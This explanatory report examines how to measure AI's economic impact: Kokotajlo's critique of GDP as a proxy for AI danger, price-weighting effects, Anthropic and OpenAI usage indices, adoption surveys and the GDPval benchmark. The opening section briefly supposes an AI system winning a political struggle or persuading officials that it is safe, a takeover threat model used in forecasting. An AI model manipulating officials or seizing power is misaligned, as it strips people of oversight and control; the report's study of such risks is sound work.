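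Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI capability would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the advances and the delays might differ. To speed up the world economy, firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI system might need only a few copies and much less time to win a political struggle or persuade officials that it is safe. Governments could also keep their best systems for themselves, as in a cold war, and systems that nobody sells would add little to output.

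Price also affects which work AI does. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI with human-level abilities costs $10,000 an hour to run. Nobody would use it to replace a translator who earns $40 an hour, but a government or a company might pay for one copy to plan a campaign. Its price would have to fall 250-fold to match the translator's wage, which would take about two years at the 13-fold annual decline Roodman and Bye found, and more than ten at Zhu's 1.7-fold.

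Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example of power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Hacking is a more recent example of a capability that matters before it affects output. GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at exploiting recent software flaws, in a year when American output per hour grew by an ordinary 2.1%.

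### Why nearly free goods count for little

GDP can also miss a large change that has already happened, because it weights each good by its current price. For example, an economy might spend $99 on housing, food and care and $1 on translation. If AI makes translation 1,000 times cheaper, people buy 100 times as much, and nothing else changes, spending on translation falls to 10 cents. Measured growth then depends on which prices statisticians use.

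| Prices used as weights | Growth in total output |
|---|---|
| Old prices | 99% |
| Prices updated continuously as translation gets cheaper | 1.8% |
| New prices | 0.1% |

American statistics use the method in the middle row, known as chaining, but update prices at intervals rather than continuously. In this calculation, which assumes a constant elasticity of demand, even a hundredfold increase in translation looks like a year of modest growth. The cost disease also holds down measured growth, because spending shifts towards whatever AI doesn't make cheaper.

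GDP values output at current prices, so a service that AI makes almost free can add little to it. This is reasonable for measuring the market value of production, because current prices show roughly what one more unit is worth to a buyer. Using the old prices would value the hundredth translation as highly as the first, although people order it only because it is almost free. But the small contribution to GDP is a poor measure of how much AI can do.

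### In defence of GDP

One objection Kokotajlo considered is that every proxy for danger is imperfect, and GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. He replied that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. That is persuasive for deciding what to worry about, but a forecaster who wants to settle a bet or check a prediction still needs something measurable.

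Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo's answer was that faster growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do so many could probably also do at least one dangerous thing. The productivity formula partly supports him. Using Acemoglu's labour share, productivity would rise by about 16% if AI took over 30% of tasks and eliminated their labour costs. Spread over ten years, that adds only about 1.5% a year, but over three years it adds about 5% a year, which would be hard to miss. How much warning GDP gives therefore depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

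Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than GDP. Share prices respond sooner than GDP, but they also depend on who keeps the gains, a problem that productivity statistics largely avoid.

GDP and productivity remain the right measures for questions about the economy. Budget forecasters, for example, need to know whether AI raises output, however capable the models are. The US Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI's effect on productivity to its projections in February 2026. It estimates that growth 0.1 percentage points a year slower would add roughly $300 billion to federal deficits over a decade. Ordinary growth is weak evidence of what AI can do, but several years of productivity growth at 6%, nearly twice the rate of the computer boom, would be hard to explain without AI.

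## Records and surveys of AI use, task by task

Productivity statistics change only after many firms have changed how they work. AI companies' usage records show sooner, and in far more detail, what people ask AI to do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish studies of these records, and statistical agencies and pollsters ask firms and workers how much they use AI. Researchers also test models on the same kinds of work, so forecasters can compare what AI can do with what people use it for.

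### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Most of these studies rely on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. People's conversations with AI are private and too numerous for researchers to read, so they have language models match the conversations to tasks.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matches public chats to O*NET tasks and describes each step. The researchers began with about 1.7 million English-language ChatGPT chats and used a model to discard the 53% unrelated to work. The model then condensed each remaining chat into a single request. Another model turned the requests and the O*NET tasks into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and the researchers took the three nearest tasks for each request. A final model removed any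 task that didn't involve the same core skill as the request. About 85% of the work chats kept at least one task.

If an engineer asks ChatGPT to translate a washing-machine manual, the chat will probably count towards translators' work. Figures for an occupation therefore describe a kind of work, not the jobs of the people who asked. Matching chats to occupations can also mislead. Somerstep and colleagues found a surprising amount of AI use in protective services, which include the police, because some tasks in those occupations involve translation.

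Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude in a similar way. Anthropic built a privacy tool that groups conversations into topics, so its researchers see totals instead of individual conversations.

The index also records how people work with the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classifies use as *automation* when a user wants Claude to complete a task and either hands it over outright (directive use) or sends corrections until the result is right. Use counts as *augmentation* when the user learns from Claude, asks it to check something or develops the work with it. For example, asking Claude to translate a contract is automation, while asking it whether your own translation of a clause is accurate is augmentation.

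Anthropic's January 2026 report added measures of task complexity, skills, autonomy, success and purpose (work, study or private life). Claude estimates them by answering standard questions about each conversation, so the success rate is based on Claude's rating of its own work.

### What the Claude records show

Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose from 27% of conversations around the end of 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Automation made up 77% of use by companies that connected Claude to their own software, compared with about half of use on Claude's website. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model for sorting the conversations. The older model classified 45% of the August conversations as automation, compared with 49% for the newer one, but the upward trend remained.

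Anthropic's March 2026 report covers one week in February, about three months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. On Claude's website, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% in November. The share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%. In about 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, almost the same share as in November.

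The average US wage for the tasks in these conversations fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Programmers had moved their work to Claude Code, which the website figures don't include, while new users were asking about sports results and the weather. A forecaster could misread the fall as a sign that Claude had become less useful for valuable work, when coding agents had just become good enough to triple Anthropic's revenue.

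The success rate also depends on who is using Claude. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about three points within the same narrow task, and about four after Anthropic also controlled for the model, country and type of use. Experienced users may have learned to ask better, or people who had poor results may have stopped using Claude. In either case, an influx of new users could lower the average success rate even while the model was improving.

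In Anthropic's June 2026 report, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took one prompt. When both products ran the same class of model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Delegation can therefore increase because people switch products, even if the model stays the same.

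### ChatGPT in organisations

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations, in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). They used a model to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. All the messages were sent six months after the organisation had signed up. In a typical week, more than half of active users used ChatGPT to write documents or technical text, and nearly half used it for technical work on computers. Many also used it for research, planning, legal questions or finance. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

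The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced increased sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The number produced for firms that had already signed up by June 2025 increased almost fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers rather than new ones.

The timing of the growth is more informative than the totals. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of firms, whether they had signed up two years or a few months earlier. If firms had only been learning to use the product, early customers should have accelerated first. The simultaneous acceleration points to a common cause, such as better models or new features. It could also reflect longer answers, since a newer model may produce more text for the same request.

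### Longer tasks for coding agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing whole pieces of work to an agent. They had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need, without AI, to do each request in a sample. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

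These shares would also rise if people sent more requests of the same kind, since each one is another chance to include a long task. If every request has the same chance p of being a long one, the share of users who send at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p unchanged, users would have had to send 14 times as many requests to produce the increase in eight-hour tasks, but only 2.8 times as many to produce the increase in one-hour tasks. With 2.8 times as many requests, the share of users sending an eight-hour task would have reached only about 6%. By this rough calculation, most of the increase in eight-hour tasks came from people giving Codex longer jobs.

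The estimates measure what people asked Codex to do, not whether it succeeded. They come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and those people may differ from other users. Still, people rarely keep giving day-long jobs to a tool that fails at them, so the trend is good evidence that the agents had become more capable.

### How many firms and workers use AI

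Surveys reach people who use other companies' models or none at all, but their results vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025 whose estimates of AI adoption ranged from 18% to 78%.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose ten firms employ 200 people. Nine of them have five workers each and don't use AI. The tenth has 155 workers, and 80 of them use AI for an hour of their eight-hour day. Then 10% of firms use AI, 78% of people work at a firm that uses it, 40% of people use it themselves, and AI is involved in 5% of working hours.

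The real figures look similar. Their sources include a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Gallup poll described in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, *AI and Time at Work*, by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026). The estimate of working hours comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey.

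| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | End of 2025 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of workers | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to senior executives | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | Nov 2025 | 12% |
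| Work hours in which people use generative AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Aug 2025 | about 6% |
| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly (Northeastern) | Summer 2026 | 45% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | Aug 2026 | 53% |
| Employees who use it daily (Gallup) | Aug 2026 | 16% |

The share of firms using AI has since risen. In May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that the share had stayed between 17% and 20% since December 2025. It was a quarter in the Census figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

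Differences in whom the surveys sample explain only part of the disagreement, though Allen thinks they explain most of it. Large firms use AI most and employ most people, but about 57% of US firms have fewer than five workers. When the Census Bureau weighted its survey by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to the executives' 78%. The rest must come largely from the questions and the people answering them. Allen suggests that Census respondents may count only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

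Small changes in wording can affect survey results too. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share of manufacturers answering yes rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than two and a half times its previous level. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for a boom in factories' use of AI.

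Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate of work hours is a better guide to the economic effect of AI than the number of users. If about 6% of all work hours involve generative AI and roughly four in ten workers use it, the average user works with it for about a seventh of their hours. Users differ widely, though. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight hours a week or more, and those workers account for over half of all the hours saved. If they use a better model for more of their work, total savings could rise sharply while the number of users barely changes.

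The reported benefits mostly involve doing existing work faster. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most say collaboration and mental effort haven't changed. According to Gallup, 65% of employees in organisations that have introduced AI say it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. These findings are all self-reported, and the executives surveyed about their firms' productivity reported larger gains than their revenue figures implied.

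### Testing AI on the same kinds of work

Usage records can't show what AI could do if people asked. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built the benchmark *GDPval* to measure this directly, and described usage data as a lagging indicator.

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, based on their own work. The tasks called for work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or an engineering design, and took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

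In the first results, in 2025, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached about 71%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the first scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

A simple calculation shows what these scores might be worth. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking the model's attempt and does the whole seven-hour task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

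1 + (1 − w) × 7 hours,

where w is the chance that the attempt is good enough. At w = 0.476 this is 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. At 0.71 it is 3 hours, and with a perfect model it is still 1 hour. As models improve, the time people spend checking becomes the limit.

The tasks in *GDPval* are easier than real jobs in some ways. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model all the context it needed and allowed it one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. They left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised software or talking to other people, and models did worse when given less context. This may explain why a model can match professionals on *GDPval* while neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

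Somerstep and colleagues measured both AI use and AI ability. For nine occupations that were common in their chats, they generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from O*NET tasks and had an agent running Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, work through them with software tools. The agent scored an average of 4.1 out of 5 for following the right overall sequence of steps, but got only about 60% of the individual tool calls right. When it worked with a simulated user, it completed the workflow better but made less accurate tool calls. The agent generally completed more of the scenarios than people's actual use of AI would suggest.

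Part of that gap comes from the study's design. Many of the chats were with models as old as GPT-3.5, but the test used a model from 2026. Somerstep and colleagues counted a task as in use if it appeared at least four times in their data, so a larger collection of chats would have shown more use. They found AI use in at least three quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations, compared with 4% in Anthropic's first index. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software tools and the user, so the test results may not carry over to real workplaces.

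### The gap between ability and use

The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is itself a useful indicator. The earlier revenue formula included c, the share of remote work that AI can do, and d, the share of that work that people give it. Revenue alone can't separate the two, but tests like *GDPval* provide evidence about c, and usage records provide evidence about d.

Suppose AI can do 20% of an occupation's tasks and workers use it for 2%. A year later it can do 40% and they use it for 6%.

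| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 40% |
| Tasks people use it for | 2% | 6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 18 | 34 |
| Use as a share of ability | 10% | 15% |

Use tripled because AI's ability doubled and the share of that ability people used rose by half. The gap between ability and use almost doubled in points even though workers were catching up, so forecasters should track the ratio of use to ability as well as the difference.

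A large gap can mean that diffusion is slow, so revenue and productivity could grow even if models stop improving. It can also mean that tests exaggerate what models can do, as Dwarkesh Patel would argue. Comparing groups of people who have the same model helps tell these explanations apart.

In June 2026, Johnston and colleagues compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT among OpenAI's staff, users in outside organisations and individual users. Codex produced 99.8% of the AI-generated text, measured in tokens, for OpenAI's staff, 63.3% for users in outside organisations and 16.5% for individual users, and ChatGPT produced the rest. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents working at once at some point in a week, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on the models' capability, it would look similar wherever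 people had the same model.

OpenAI's employees have unlimited use, training and colleagues who know the tools, and their employer wants them to use its products. Their usage shows what people do with AI when little stands in the way, but other firms may never use it as heavily. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's staff used Codex about as much as outside organisations did in June 2026, which puts those organisations roughly six months to a year behind. Use can grow quickly once a team starts. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring of 2026.

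Even without those barriers, people have limited time to supervise AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs and workplaces. A gap that persists for these reasons is weak evidence of the models' limits.

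In Anthropic's June 2026 report, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do on its own. Their estimates were higher than the share of tasks for which people used Claude, but lower than researchers' estimates of what a language model could do in theory. More than a third expected AI to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. But 30% of these users worked in computing or mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US jobs, and only 12% were women.

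### What the records miss

Each AI company has data on only its own customers. If programmers moved from Claude to Codex, Anthropic's index would show less coding even if nobody had stopped using AI for it. People who run an open model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. That group still seems small, since Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open-source models. But they note that such models were gaining ground quickly among heavy users.

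Privacy rules make it harder to find mistakes in how conversations are sorted. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 Claude conversations through its privacy tool. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the originals to check. Anthropic's own staff spend weeks rewording their questions. The outside groups had to practise on a public set of chats instead, and some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations, which are less casual.

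Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Its contracts allowed the researchers to publish unwelcome findings, but it kept the right to review them for privacy, accuracy and confidential information. Without such access, outsiders must rely on what companies publish about themselves or on public chats that over-represent casual use. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit if customers believe AI use is spreading quickly.

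Conversation counts also don't measure value, since a request for a haiku counts as much as a request to rebuild a company's accounts. Token counts are a better measure of computing use but only a rough guide to value. Anthropic's June report found that conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

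### Which measures respond first

The arrival of useful coding agents in the winter of 2025–26 is a natural test of these measures. The table compares several of them before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Codex users who sent a request worth eight hours or more | 2.1% (Dec 2025) | 25.6% (May 2026) |
| Codex users who sent a request worth an hour or more | 35.4% (Dec 2025) | 70.2% (May 2026) |
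| Occupations in which people had used Claude for a quarter of tasks | 49% (Nov 2025) | about 49% (Feb 2026) |
| Average wage for tasks on Claude's website | $49.30 (Nov 2025) | $47.90 (Feb 2026) |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% (Dec 2025) | 17–20% (Dec 2025–May 2026) |

Task length should respond first to new capability, because existing users can try a longer job on the day a better model comes out, without a new contract or a manager's permission. Task length is also close to what forecasters want to know, since the length of work an agent can handle is itself a measure of capability. Researchers should follow the same users over time and record whether the agent finished the job, so that new customers and failed attempts don't distort the trend.

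Whole-task delegation should follow soon after, once people trust the results. This measure is harder to interpret because it also depends on which product people use. Directive use rose strongly in 2025, but in February 2026 use of Claude's website shifted slightly back towards augmentation while more coding moved to Claude Code. To show whether people are delegating more, figures must cover all of a company's products and compare the same kinds of task.

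The spread of AI use across occupations should respond last to a new advance, because people in new fields have to discover that AI can help them and then change how they work. Anthropic's figure also counts every task ever observed, so it can't fall if people stop using Claude for some of them. It is better suited to forecasting how widely AI will affect jobs than to detecting a new advance.

METR is working on a measure that could separate the models' progress from changes in their users more directly. Using Claude Code records, it has Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compares that with the time the task actually took with different models. Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. The estimates agree reasonably well with times recorded in an earlier study of software developers. But people may also give newer models different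 work, and METR would have to rule that out before crediting the whole improvement to the models.
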